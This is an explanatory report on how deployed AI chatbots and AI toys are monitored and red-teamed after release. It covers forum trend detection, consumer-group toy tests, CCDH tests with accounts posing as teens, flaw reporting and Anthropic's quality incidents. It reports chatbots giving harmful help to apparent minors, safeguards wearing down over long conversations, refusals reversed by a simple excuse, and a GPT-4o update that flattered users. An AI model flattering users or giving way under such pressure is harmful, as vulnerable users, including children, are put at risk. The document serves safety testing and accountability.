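2. Each day it checks how well those features describe the new posts. When the evidence shows that the error has grown more than 5% above its original level, the program raises an alert and learns a new set from everything posted so far. This happened three times, in September 2023, April 2024 and April 2025.
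3. A person chooses which features to watch. The program records how common each one has been and sets a threshold 5% above that level.
4. Each day the program tests whether the feature has risen above its threshold, and sends an alert once the evidence is strong enough. The person can restart the test when the company releases a new model.

An ordinary statistical test with a 5% risk of a false alarm will almost certainly give one if someone runs it every day for three years. PuLSE avoids this by treating the test as a series of bets that the feature has become more common. The program starts with an imaginary dollar and each day multiplies its money by 1 + s(x − m), where x is the day's share of posts with the feature, m is the threshold and s is a stake between 0 and 1, which the program adjusts using data from earlier days.

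If the true share is at or below the threshold, these bets do not make money on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever turning 1 dollar into 10 to at most 10%, however long the betting continues. The program therefore waits for 10 dollars before raising an alarm. If it watches ten features, it divides the 10% risk among them and waits for 100 dollars on each. A separate control keeps the expected proportion of unnecessary alerts about outdated features to 10% or less.

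This caution takes time. With the full stake and a share two percentage points above the threshold, the money grows by 2% a day and takes about four months to reach 10 dollars.

One of the features learned in April 2024 was for emotional reliance on AI as a therapist or confidant. If a monitor had restarted the test at the release of GPT-4o and watched only that feature, it would have raised an alarm on October 20, 2024. Watching three features would have delayed the alarm to October 29, watching ten to November 13, and watching all 64 to December 16.

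The result depends more on having the right feature than on the number of features monitored. The first set of features, from March 2023, included one about using ChatGPT as a therapist, but it matched later posts so poorly that no test based on it raised an alarm. The second set had only a broader feature for medical and psychological advice. Monitoring that feature alone would have raised an alarm in late November or December 2024, while monitoring ten features would have delayed the alarm until March or April 2025. A feature for gratitude towards ChatGPT would have raised one in October, but the researchers concede that nobody might have thought to monitor it.

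Someone using PuLSE in 2024 would have had to pick out the therapy feature without knowing what happened later. The published alarm dates cover only a few features that are obviously interesting in hindsight, so they don't show how many other real but unimportant trends that person would have had to sort through.

OpenAI's August 2024 safety document for GPT-4o had a section on emotional reliance, which reported language suggesting that some users were forming bonds with the model. Dai and colleagues include that section in their timeline, yet they describe the October alarm as months ahead of any public acknowledgement by the company. The alarm would have added public evidence that this kind of use was growing, and outsiders could have produced that evidence.

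### What a rising share of posts means

PuLSE limits false alarms about the share of posts, but a larger share does not necessarily mean that something happens more often. Dai and colleagues stress that posts reflect what users think is worth posting about at the time. Programming fell from 5.0% of posts to 1.6% over the three years, and education from 5.1% to 1.2%, while ChatGPT's user base kept growing. Most likely, using ChatGPT for code or homework no longer seemed worth posting about, and some of the discussion may have moved to specialised forums. Posts about a fault can also decline because people have got used to it.

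The rise in therapy posts is a reason to suspect that this use really grew, since these posts should have declined too if only novelty mattered. But people may also have become more willing to talk about it as they saw others doing so, and some newspapers were covering chatbot therapy by late 2024, which may have prompted more posts. A rise in therapy posts also does not by itself show a rise in harm. Of the posts about therapy but not attachment, 20% also included a story of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts.

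Like other counts of complaints, these shares do not show how common a problem is. In the week after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 406 of 1,332 posts complaining about the change, or 30.5%, involved emotional use. By OpenAI's own figures, such use accounts for 1.9% of messages. Dai and colleagues take the gap as some evidence of how much emotional use mattered to users. That seems fair, but one percentage is a share of complaint posts and the other a share of messages, and neither gives the number of people who were distressed.

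Reddit's users are also younger, whiter, better educated and more often male than the public. Very young users of AI products, such as three-year-olds with talking toys, don't post there. On r/ChatGPT, at least, posts come from many people rather than a few enthusiasts. The typical user in the study posted once, and about half of each day's posts came from first-time posters.

A small organised group could distort these numbers. At the forum's median of 107 posts a day, a rise from 0.7% to 3.0% is roughly 75 extra posts a month, which 75 people could produce by writing one each. Nothing suggests that this happened with the therapy posts, which came from 2,052 different accounts. However, the study filtered out short or ignored posts, and that would not stop a group whose members wrote at length and commented on each other's posts. Automated accounts also turn up in this kind of data. In the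 study by Li and colleagues, the account that tweeted most about Apple Card was a bot that recombined news headlines.

A single post is hard to check because most of the conversation is usually missing. A screenshot of a shocking reply may leave out the request that led to it, and during the GPT-4o episode some users provoked dangerous answers to show that they could. People with the most intimate conversations have good reason not to publish them. Posts about therapy mentioned privacy worries roughly twice as often as the average post on r/ChatGPT.

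### Support forums and app stores

*Like a Therapist, But Not* (Aghakhani and Rezapour, 2026) examined 47 Reddit communities for people with conditions such as anxiety, trauma and obsessive-compulsive disorder, rather than general ChatGPT forums, which attract people interested in ChatGPT. The study began with 4.7 million posts from November 2022 to August 2025. Keyword searches and a language model narrowed these to 6,206 that appeared to discuss AI for emotional support. Of those, 1,080 were advertising or off-topic, leaving 5,126 in which people described using AI this way or asked about it.

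Most of these posts were neutral about AI, and positive ones outnumbered negative ones. People were most positive when the chatbot helped with a specific task or goal, such as coping with anxiety. Those who used it for companionship more often reported risks, including dependence and worsening symptoms. The trend on r/ChatGPT does not separate helpful uses from worrying ones in this way. The same caution about prevalence applies here, and the labels, which language models assigned, are imperfect. The model that labelled risks scored 0.84 out of 1 against human judgement on a standard accuracy measure.

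App-store reviews are another public source, particularly for companion apps that have no large forum. Each review is dated and concerns one product, so a reader can compare complaints before and after an update. But reviewers cannot reply to each other to discuss a fault, ask for a missing transcript or confirm that they got the same result. Booking.com's guests had this problem when many of them independently noticed the inflated scores. Each had to test the system alone and warn others in a hotel review.

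Flattery can raise a product's average star rating, just as it can earn a thumbs-up. Praise solicited by developers and complaints posted by competitors can also skew the average. Written reviews are more useful, especially when several people describe the same behaviour in enough detail for a tester to try to reproduce it.

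## Red-teaming of released products

Red-teamers deliberately look for faults, whereas ratings, posts and reviews come from users who have already run into one. Companies do much of this testing before launch. Once a product is on sale, anyone who can buy it or open an account can also test it as the public gets it, with its filters, memory and default settings in place.

### One exercise from start to finish

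In a hypothetical example, a small charity wants to test a talking owl sold for children aged four to eight. It picks one harm and one type of user, because "Is the owl safe?" is too vague to test. The charity decides to test whether the owl will help a five-year-old get hold of medicines. The testers buy two owls from an ordinary shop, because a sample from the maker might have special settings. They set the child's age to five and record the date, the software version and every other setting. An adult plays the child.

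Next the testers write 20 scenarios. Some are plain questions that a five-year-old might ask. In others the subject comes up gradually during a story, or the child keeps asking after a refusal. Some take two minutes and some take most of an hour, because the length of a conversation can affect how well safeguards work. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that its safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges and can degrade in long ones. The testers run every scenario ten times on a freshly reset owl, which makes 200 conversations, and repeat some of them on an owl with weeks of stored chats.

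Testers need a scoring rule before they see any replies, and mixed replies are the hardest to score. When Murray and colleagues asked a toy bear where to find knives, it mentioned a kitchen drawer and a knife block but also advised asking an adult for help. Scorers might disagree about whether that answer passes. Under the charity's rule, any reply that gives a location fails, even if it includes a warning. Two people score each transcript separately, and the charity publishes how often they disagree.

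A yes-or-no score suits medicines but is too coarse for some harms. ISD's *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026) examined how general chatbots and companion apps respond to antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. It assessed whether the responses started, interrupted, sustained or intensified a harmful line of conversation, and distinguished between priming someone for extremism, reinforcing views they already hold, and escalating towards action.

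Suppose the owl fails in 24 of the 200 conversations, including eight runs of the same long story. The charity sends the transcripts to the maker, which announces a fix a month later. The testers run that story 20 more times and get no failures. This is encouraging, but a fix that only cut the failure rate from 80% to 5% would still produce 20 clean runs about 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). They would need about 60 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%. They should also reword the story, in case the maker only blocked the phrases in the transcripts, and ask some harmless questions about doctors, to check that the fix hasn't made the owl refuse to discuss them.

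### Testers, access and money

Several kinds of people do this work, and their access depends largely on who employs them.

| Who tests | Usual access | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Logs, settings, unreleased versions | The company |
| Contractors | Whatever the company grants for the job | The company |
| Bounty hunters | The public product, sometimes a special account | The company, for each finding it accepts |
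| Visitors to public events | A prepared account for a short session | Organisers, sponsors or companies |
| Academics | The public product and the developer version | Universities and research funders |
| Consumer and child-safety groups | Products they buy, ordinary accounts, the developer version | Mostly donors |
| Journalists | The same as consumer groups | Their news outlet |

Unlike outsiders, company staff can switch off one filter at a time to see which part failed, and they can test a fix before the public gets it. But the company decides what its staff and contractors look for and whether anyone else hears about what they find.

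A safety bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find faults, an idea that companies took from software security. It brings in people the company would never have thought to hire. The company still decides which faults qualify, so if it offers a bounty for dangerous chemistry advice, it will not pay someone who finds that a toy begs children not to leave. Dai and colleagues add that bounty programs for algorithmic faults typically resolve reports one at a time and rarely look for patterns across them. They also note that red-teaming often takes place before release and with groups chosen in advance.

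Consumer groups can choose which harms to test for and publish what they find, but they know little about the products they test. Murray and colleagues fully tested three toys and could not establish which model two of them used. For one of those two, the only clue was a fine-print list of companies that might receive a child's data. Groups that depend on donations and campaign for new laws also have a reason to choose alarming scenarios, so how they chose them deserves scrutiny even when the transcripts are sound.

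Test results can also depend on how testers access a model. A company may sell the same model to developers through an API (a connection for other programs) without the system prompt and filters of its consumer app. For the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), Canadian researchers tested both versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, but only the consumer version of Meta AI, which had no public API at the time. The rate of harmful responses ranged from under 2% on the most resistant developer system to about two-thirds on the most permissive consumer system. This range reflects differences between companies as well as between versions, but it is still a good reason not to assume that an API result holds for the app.

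### Testing toys two years running

Murray and colleagues tested toys for the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group that has published a toy-safety report every year for four decades. In 2025 they bought four toys with built-in chatbots, one of which could not stay online long enough to be useful. The others were Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy; Grok, a $99 stuffed rocket from Curio that is unrelated to xAI's chatbot; and Miko 3, a $199 robot for ages five to ten. The researchers tried brief exchanges and conversations of ten minutes to an hour. They also examined privacy, parental controls and features that encourage longer play.

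Early in a conversation, all three toys tended to dodge questions about sex, drugs and violence or refer the user to an adult, though Kumma often gave some information first. Over longer conversations, Kumma's safeguards broke down. Running on its default model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the bear discussed sexual practices in detail and brought up others the researchers had not mentioned. Running on a Mistral model, which owners could select instead, it explained how to light a match. Miko 3, with the user's age set to five, suggested looking for matches in a kitchen drawer or near the fireplace.

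Miko 3 normally did not retain earlier prompts, which probably made it a duller companion but also gave conversations little chance to drift. It did worse when users wanted to leave. When a researcher asked how it would feel if they left, the robot answered that it would be "very sad", and when told that the user wanted to play with friends, it sometimes started a music video.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies within about a week of the report, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). FoloToy temporarily stopped selling the bear, and Combs (2025) reports that the company changed it after an internal safety audit. By December the bear was back on sale, and PIRG found that it no longer gave instructions for lighting matches or talked about sexual kinks, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing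 sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. OpenAI's suspension could have addressed only part of the problem, because the match-lighting instructions came from another company's model.

In 2026 PIRG tested seven toys. ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* lists improvements in Kumma and Miko 3, and parents can now turn off Miko 3's chatbot. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which failed for the second year in a row, and a newcomer, the GoLabs AI Panda, both eventually gave sexually explicit information. A PIRG associate told CBS News (*Maryland group shares annual "Trouble in Toyland" list ahead of holiday shopping*) that all seven toys gave some information about where to find dangerous household objects, and that two gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match.

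In KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, the report's co-author R.J. Cross says the bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes and the panda's after 30 to 40. A five-minute test of a new panda would therefore have missed the problem. The panda could also remember conversations for at least a month. Once its safeguards had worn down, turning it off and on again did not restore them, so an older brother's conversation might affect what the panda later said to a younger child.

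Amazon, Walmart and Macy's took down their listings for the flagged toys after PIRG shared its findings. NBC News journalists and the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the child-safety group Common Sense Media, had also tested toys, and Amazon later removed products they had examined, according to 24tv.ua's *Amazon прибирає з продажу іграшки зі штучним інтелектом через загрози для дітей*.

Amazon then went further by requiring brands to get its approval before selling AI toys on its site, Giella (2026) reports in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*. The products it removed included toys from Miko, even though PIRG had just noted improvements in the Miko 3. The tests were not the only pressure, as more than 150 organisations and experts had written to Amazon and eBay to demand removal. Fairplay, one of the groups behind the letter, complained that Amazon had missed a few toys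 and had not explained how approval would work. Fairplay also said that eBay had not yet taken the same step.

Miko told Giella that its robot outperforms leading general-purpose AI models on the company's own child-safety benchmarks. That may be true, but the PIRG results are better evidence of improvement, because an independent tester tested the toy again a year later. The results are weak evidence about the market as a whole. PIRG chose the toys it tested, and Murray and colleagues cite a count of more than 1,500 AI toy companies in China alone.

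### Accounts posing as 13-year-olds

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning non-profit, used a more standardised design to test ChatGPT. Its report *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025) describes three accounts created for invented 13-year-olds: a depressed girl with suicidal thoughts, a girl fixated on losing weight, and a boy who wanted to impress friends with alcohol and drugs. Researchers held conversations of up to two hours on each account and included 20 prepared prompts. The depressed girl's account received advice about self-harm within two minutes and a suicide plan within 65 minutes.

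For *Fake friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate sent each of the 60 prompts through the API 20 times. It classed 638 of the 1,200 responses (53%) as harmful, and 297 of those also suggested a way to continue the conversation. When ChatGPT refused, a simple excuse for asking was often enough to change its answer.

The 53% figure comes from the developer version, so it may not hold for the consumer version that the teenagers' accounts used. It is also less informative than a rate based on 1,200 different questions, because the results came from repeating 60 prompts. The percentage would be the same whether 32 prompts always failed and 28 never did, or all 60 failed about half the time, but a company would fix those two problems quite differently.

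The conversations are solid evidence, since the Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of them. PBS News' *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025) reports the AP's finding that the chatbot typically warned against a risky activity and then gave a detailed, personalised plan for it. OpenAI replied that it was still working on how ChatGPT recognises and responds to sensitive situations.

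The group has since compared GPT-5 with GPT-4. According to its slides, published by Better Internet for Kids (2026), 53% of GPT-5's responses and 43% of GPT-4's were harmful. GPT-5 invited a follow-up in 99% of its responses, and GPT-4 did so in 9%. If both models received the same prompts, the comparison is more useful than either percentage alone, because the choice of prompts affects both figures.

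In March 2026 the group and CNN applied the idea to ten chatbots. For the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Killer Apps*, testers asked for help planning school shootings, bombings and assassinations. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports a total of more than 700 responses to accounts for 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland. The testers included clues to the users' motives, such as racist remarks, to give the chatbots reason to be suspicious.

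Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. ASIS International reports that Perplexity helped in 100% of its responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude actively discouraged the user in 76%. The differences between chatbots matter more than the average because a company whose chatbot nearly always helps cannot easily argue that no chatbot could have recognised these requests when a competitor's usually did.

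### Why a success rate is not a prevalence

A parent can't tell from these percentages how likely a child is to get a harmful answer, because they don't measure how often real conversations resemble the tests. In a hypothetical example, testers try 20 scenarios on each of two chatbots and get harmful answers in eight, a rate of 40% for both. Each chatbot has a million conversations a week. Ten of them resemble the test scenarios on the first chatbot, which people mostly use for help with spreadsheets, compared with 2,000 on the second, which is popular with lonely teenagers.

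| | Spreadsheet helper | Teenagers' companion |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in the test | 40% | 40% |
| Similar real conversations per week | 10 | 2,000 |
| Expected harmful conversations per week | 4 | 800 |

The second chatbot does 200 times as much harm of this kind, yet the two have identical test results. The example is already generous to red-teaming, because it assumes that real users in those situations get harmful replies as often as the testers did.

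Testers can also change the success rate without any change in the product. If they replaced ten of the unsuccessful scenarios with slight variations on a successful one, the rate would probably be about 90%. They could do this without being dishonest, because someone who has found a weakness naturally wants to explore it.

The rate can show whether a fault is possible and, if the scenarios stay the same, whether one version or product resists them better than another.

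### "Nobody talks to it like that"

A company can object that such tests are unrealistic because no child would press a toy for half an hour like an adult who knows what to look for. Murray and colleagues partly agree. They think a child is unlikely to ask these questions in the same way, and they mention that someone needed more aggressive prompting to get dangerous information from another Curio toy.

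The objection weakens any claim about how often children hear such things, but does much less to weaken the claim that the toy can say them. Some of PIRG's findings also needed no pressure. When one researcher said "Hey Miko, dance", the robot misheard its name as the title of a shooting game for players aged 17 and over and started talking about the game. This happened to several researchers, none of whom was trying to provoke it. The worst material from Kumma, the bear, included ideas that the researchers had not raised. A young child could set off the same escalation by repeating one word heard at school, without understanding any of it.

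Rare conversations also become numerous across hundreds of millions of users. The violent scenarios have some basis in reality. The Center for Countering Digital Hate points out that before a school shooting in Canada, OpenAI staff had flagged the suspect's use of ChatGPT as linked to potential violence and banned the account. This shows that people with such intentions use chatbots, though not that the chatbot helped the attacker.

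How realistic a test must be depends on the product. For a toy marketed to three-year-olds, one explicit conversation is enough to prove a fault, as one screenshot was for Google Photos. A chatbot for adults has legitimate reasons to discuss sex, drugs and weapons, so testers have to show that it ignored signs that the user was young or dangerous. Outsiders can't determine how often similar conversations happen in real use, but a company that finds the test scenarios far-fetched can search its own logs for them and publish the number.

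### Reporting a flaw, and protecting the person who found it

PIRG's transcripts led shops to act, but an engineer who wants to repair the owl needs the more exact information that a flaw report is meant to provide. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) argues for better channels for such reports and legal protection for people who test in good faith. Dai and colleagues say the paper includes a legal and policy overview, a classification of existing ways to disclose flaws and a sample procedure for reporting them.

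A useful report on the owl would give the software version, the settings, the date and the full conversation. Unlike most security bugs, this fault appears only some of the time, so the report should also state that the long story triggered it in eight of ten runs and explain what the testers counted as a failure. It should say who could be hurt and suggest what the owl should have said.

The charity then has to decide who should receive its report. The toymaker wrote the system prompt, another company supplied the model, and a shop is still selling the owl. Other toys with the same model may share the fault. Responsibility was also divided in the case of Kumma, FoloToy's bear. OpenAI told Murray and colleagues that it monitors its services for violations and requires its business customers to keep minors safe, but it suspended FoloToy only after PIRG had reported what the bear said. If only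 the toymaker had received a report, it might have fixed Kumma, but every other toy would have stayed the same.

Testers commonly give a company time to fix a fault before they publish their findings, and they leave out details that would help someone exploit it. But parents keep buying a faulty AI toy in the meantime, and a company with no deadline may do nothing. Agreeing on a publication date limits both problems.

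Testers also take a risk, because opening an account as a 13-year-old or asking repeatedly about self-harm can break a product's terms of use. Automated monitoring may not distinguish a researcher who sends a thousand such prompts from a person in danger or someone looking for harmful material. The company could threaten to sue, or it could close the account, which might end a study halfway. A student who finds a fault by chance, without the legal advice that a large organisation can get before it starts testing, may decide not to report it.

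Legal protection for testers, often called a safe harbour, is a company's public promise not to punish good-faith research. The promise has to define good faith to be useful. Reasonable conditions are that testers use their own accounts, stay away from other people's data, go no further than they need to demonstrate the fault, and report it promptly. The promise should cover harmful behaviour as well as security holes, because otherwise the owl's testers would have no protection. It should also cover people who publish their findings. If a bounty pays testers to stay silent, the company learns about the fault, but parents, schools and other toymakers don't.

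Even a good system for flaw reports handles them one at a time. Dai and colleagues want it to feed into a larger system, in which an administrator combines reports from many users and acts when a pattern appears. For example, twelve families might each report a single odd remark by the owl that is too minor to investigate alone, but together the reports might reveal a fault in how it treats younger children.

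A safe harbour also binds only the company that offers it. If the toymaker promises not to punish the charity, the model's supplier can still cut off the charity's access. No company can waive the criminal law either. The Canadian auditors tested six of the seven kinds of harm in a proposed federal law, Bill C-34, and left out child sexual exploitation because of the material's legal status. Outside testers would need the state's permission to test for that harm.

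## Evaluation of products already in use

The charity that tested the talking owl could show that the toy sometimes tells a five-year-old where to find medicines. The charity could not estimate how often real children hear such an answer, or notice if a software update made it more common. Testers can detect such a change by regularly rerunning a fixed test, and can estimate how often children hear the answer if they have access to a random sample of real conversations.

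### Rerunning a fixed test

The simplest method is to keep running a pre-release test after the product is released. The maker of a homework chatbot might choose 500 questions, write down what counts as a correct answer to each, and record the score on release day. Every night a program sends the same questions through ordinary accounts, on the website and in the phone app, on free and paid plans. If the score falls by more than chance would explain, an engineer looks at what the company changed that day.

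Test questions have to go through the same systems as customers' messages. A copy of the model in a laboratory may answer perfectly even when a routing error or a new line in the system prompt is causing bad answers for customers. After the faults in Claude in 2025, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve the public.

A school or shop that builds a chatbot on another company's model needs to run its own tests, because the supplier can change the model, its safety policies or the hardware without changing the address the customer's program sends requests to. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), answers can then become less accurate, the model can refuse requests it used to accept, and its output can change to a form that the customer's other programs can no longer read. The paper recommends that customers treat such changes like any other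 software update and test them before relying on them. This is sound advice, but a customer who gets no notice of an update can only test it after users have already encountered the new behaviour.

A fixed test finds only the faults its designers thought of, which is how a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users passed OpenAI's evaluations in April 2025.

### Simulated users in long conversations

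Single questions can't show whether a chatbot gives way under gentle pressure. To test this without paying hundreds of people to chat for hours, researchers have a second language model play the user. For *Lost in Delusion* (2026), researchers wrote 30 characters with realistic vulnerabilities and had a language model play each one in 16-turn conversations. The researchers controlled how each character's distress developed. Another model scored every turn for safety and empathy, and human annotators checked a subset of the scores. The researchers then varied the chatbot's instructions, for example by adding a permanent safety prompt, to compare remedies on the same characters.

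Simulated users can also test a product that is already in service. *SIM-UT* (2026) needed only a WhatsApp number to reach medical triage chatbots, which advise people on how urgently they need care. In one exchange, the chatbot correctly treated the case as an emergency in its first reply. The simulated patient then played down the symptom without adding any medical information, and the chatbot withdrew the warning, a failure that a test of only the first reply would have missed.

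Simulated users are only as realistic as the model that generates them. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes repeated conversations between nine chatbots and simulated people with five kinds of vulnerability, including psychosis. The paper notes that these characters are approximations written by a language model and that nobody has calibrated them against real patients. Simulated users may also be too easily satisfied. In the triage tests, those that ended a conversation early mostly did so because they were satisfied with the answer. Real patients can also be satisfied with false reassurance, so the scorer has to judge the advice by a medical standard, regardless of whether the patient liked it.

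*DelusionEval* (2026) instead uses real conversations, drawn from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals while using chatbots. It compares the tested models' replies with those these people originally received. Because each message was written in response to the original chatbot, replaying the conversations can't show whether a better reply would have changed how the person responded. The sample also can't show how common such spirals are, because it includes only 18 people who came forward.

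### Analysing millions of real conversations

A company that wants to measure prevalence can't have staff read all its conversations, because there are too many and users have confided private things in them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built for this purpose. Suppose a man asks Claude whether the cars parked outside prove that his neighbours are watching him.

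1. A language model summarises the chat and leaves out names and other private details. The summary might read "user seeks confirmation that neighbours are monitoring him".
2. Another program puts the summary in a cluster with others of similar meaning.
3. The system discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations. A model reads a sample from each remaining cluster and writes a title and description.
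4. A model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.
5. The system arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from broad subjects down to narrow ones, and analysts browse them on a kind of map.

In a test on 19,476 invented chats with known subjects, Clio assigned 94% to the right category. Analysing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49. Analysts can use it to find patterns that no single chat reveals, such as a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. It also helped Anthropic check its safety filters, which had wrongly flagged job applications and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

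A cluster of only three people asking about their neighbours would probably disappear in the third step. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum cluster size and lets a few authorised staff trace the results to accounts. But Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is no use for finding a single extreme case and can't prove that a harm is absent. It also doesn't show what people did after they closed the chat.

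Sharma and colleagues later used Clio's methods to study disempowerment, but measured rates as well as themes. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use. The average for a whole product therefore depends heavily on how much of its use is programming. The same model in a companion app could have a much higher average without behaving any differently. The screening step also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, which by itself would make the published rates slightly too low.

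### What the 1.9% figure counts

The best-known number from this kind of analysis comes from OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model classified each message into one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. It put 1.9% under "relationships and personal reflection" and 0.4% under games and role play. The study concluded that companionship and social-emotional issues are a fairly small part of ChatGPT's use. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* went further and listed AI as "our therapist and companion" as a myth the study had refuted.

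The 1.9% figure is a share of messages, so if someone sends a hundred messages a day about spreadsheets and two at night about being lonely, only about 2% of their messages count towards it. Users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 1.9% is still roughly 50 million messages a day.

Chatterji and colleagues excluded from their sample users who gave their age as under 18, logged-out users, users who had opted out of having their chats used for training, deleted conversations, and closed or banned accounts. Teenagers are a main concern with companion chatbots, and people may well be more likely to delete or withhold their most intimate chats.

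The 1.9% figure also depends on how the categories were defined. Each message got one label, based on the kind of help the user wanted. The classifier's instructions give "I want you to be my AI girlfriend" as an example of games and role play, so it falls outside the 1.9%. A request to draft a painful letter to one's father counts as personal writing. On a small test set, the classifier also chose the broader group that contains relationships, role play and small talk less often than human annotators did. Some error inflates the figure, since a question about what to do for a tenth wedding anniversary counts as relationships.

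None of this makes 1.9% a bad estimate of the share of messages on that subject, but a message's subject doesn't show whether the reply did any harm. The study's attempt to judge the quality of the interaction worked poorly. The model's ratings agreed with those of human annotators only slightly more often than chance, and the annotators barely agreed with each other.

### Claude in August and September 2025

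In the summer of 2025, users noticed that Claude's answers were getting worse before Anthropic did, even though the company was already using canary releases, benchmarks and safety evaluations. The decline came from three overlapping faults. One of them, which began on August 5, sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine traffic change increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31.

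By then there were two more faults. One began on August 25, when Anthropic misconfigured some servers, which then occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might contain obvious errors. The fault affected two Opus models for three days and Sonnet 4 for just over a week.

The next day, engineers released new code for choosing each word of an answer. They had discovered in December 2024 that the old code sometimes dropped the most probable word, and had added a workaround. They now removed the workaround because they believed the new code fixed the cause. But the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in the software that translates Anthropic's code for Google's chips. Without it, a shortcut for finding the most probable words sometimes returned completely wrong ones. The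 bug's appearance depended on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on, and the same question could work once and fail the next time. Engineers confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

The company fixed the routing on September 4, but the fix did not reach every cloud service until September 18. It reversed the other two changes between September 2 and 12, finishing with Opus 3 after further complaints from users. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public log of the incident, listed two faults on September 9 and thanked users for detailed reports that had helped isolate them. The company's full account, published eight days later, described three faults.

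Users had some advantages over Anthropic's evaluations in noticing the decline. There were many of them, and about 30% of those who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, unlucky users got a run of bad answers in work whose usual quality they knew. Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task.

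A user who noticed that Claude had got worse could not see which server had answered, and someone else using the same model might have no trouble. The complaints mixed the symptoms of three faults across several models and platforms. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff did not connect them with a traffic change that looked routine.

Privacy rules slowed the search further. Anthropic limits when its engineers may look at users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback. Engineers could learn of a problem from a forum complaint, but the complaint did not give them access to the conversation, so they struggled to reproduce the bugs. Most users would probably want these limits to stay, and Anthropic said it would build tools for investigating public complaints without weakening the limits.

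### How many trials a rare fault takes

Anthropic has not published how much worse the misrouted answers were, but assumed figures can show why an ordinary test would miss them. Suppose Claude normally succeeds at 80% of test tasks but at only 50% when requests are misrouted, a loss of 30 percentage points. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, the overall success rate falls by 0.008 × 30 = 0.24 points, to 79.76%.

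To compare the old version with the new one, testers need roughly this many trials of each:

n ≈ 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here p is the normal success rate, 0.8, and d is the drop in the overall rate, written as a fraction. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real drop.

| Requests affected | Overall success rate | Drop (d) | Trials needed per version |
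|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 79.76% | 0.0024 | about 435,000 |
| 16% | 75.2% | 0.048 | about 1,100 |

The number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the square of the drop, so the first row, where the share of affected requests is 20 times smaller, requires 400 times as many trials. A company with 500 test tasks would have had to run the whole set about 870 times on each version to detect the fault in early August, but only two or three times during the worst hour of August 31.

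Engineers can usually do better than running more trials. If they suspect the servers for long inputs and can send tasks only to those, they can detect the full 30-point drop with just a few dozen trials. They can also choose tasks on which a broken system does much worse than a working one, and Anthropic has since developed evaluations of this kind.

Under the same assumptions, individual users could be right and still be hard to believe. Someone stuck on a faulty server would average ten failures in 20 tasks instead of the usual four. On a healthy server, at least ten failures would happen only about 0.26% of the time, so this person has good grounds for complaint. But if 100,000 users each tried 20 tasks on a healthy service, about 260 would have at least ten failures by chance, and their complaints would look much the same.

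A related calculation applies when a test finds no failures. If a fault occurs at rate p, the probability of missing it in n random trials is (1 − p)^n, or approximately e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n trials without a failure, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. This is why the owl's testers needed 60 clean runs to rule out a 5% failure rate. After a thousand clean conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 faults a week for a product with a million weekly conversations. The rule holds only if the trials are a random sample of the use in question.

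### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Six months later, three changes to Claude Code led to a similar episode. This time the faults were in the product around the model.

On March 4, Anthropic deliberately made medium the default reasoning setting for Opus 4.6, because some users had complained that the model reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. The company's tests had shown that the medium setting gave slightly worse results but was much faster for most tasks. Anthropic misjudged how much the loss in quality would matter to users, who soon complained that the tool felt less intelligent. Anyone could choose the higher setting, but most people kept the default, and Anthropic reversed the decision on April 7.

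The March 26 bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and the staff's own use of the product. To make sessions faster to resume, Anthropic had meant to delete old reasoning only once after a break of more than an hour, but the deletions continued and Claude gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. A ten-minute test in a fresh session could not trigger the bug, but programmers easily triggered it by taking a break of more than an hour. Anthropic fixed it on April 10.

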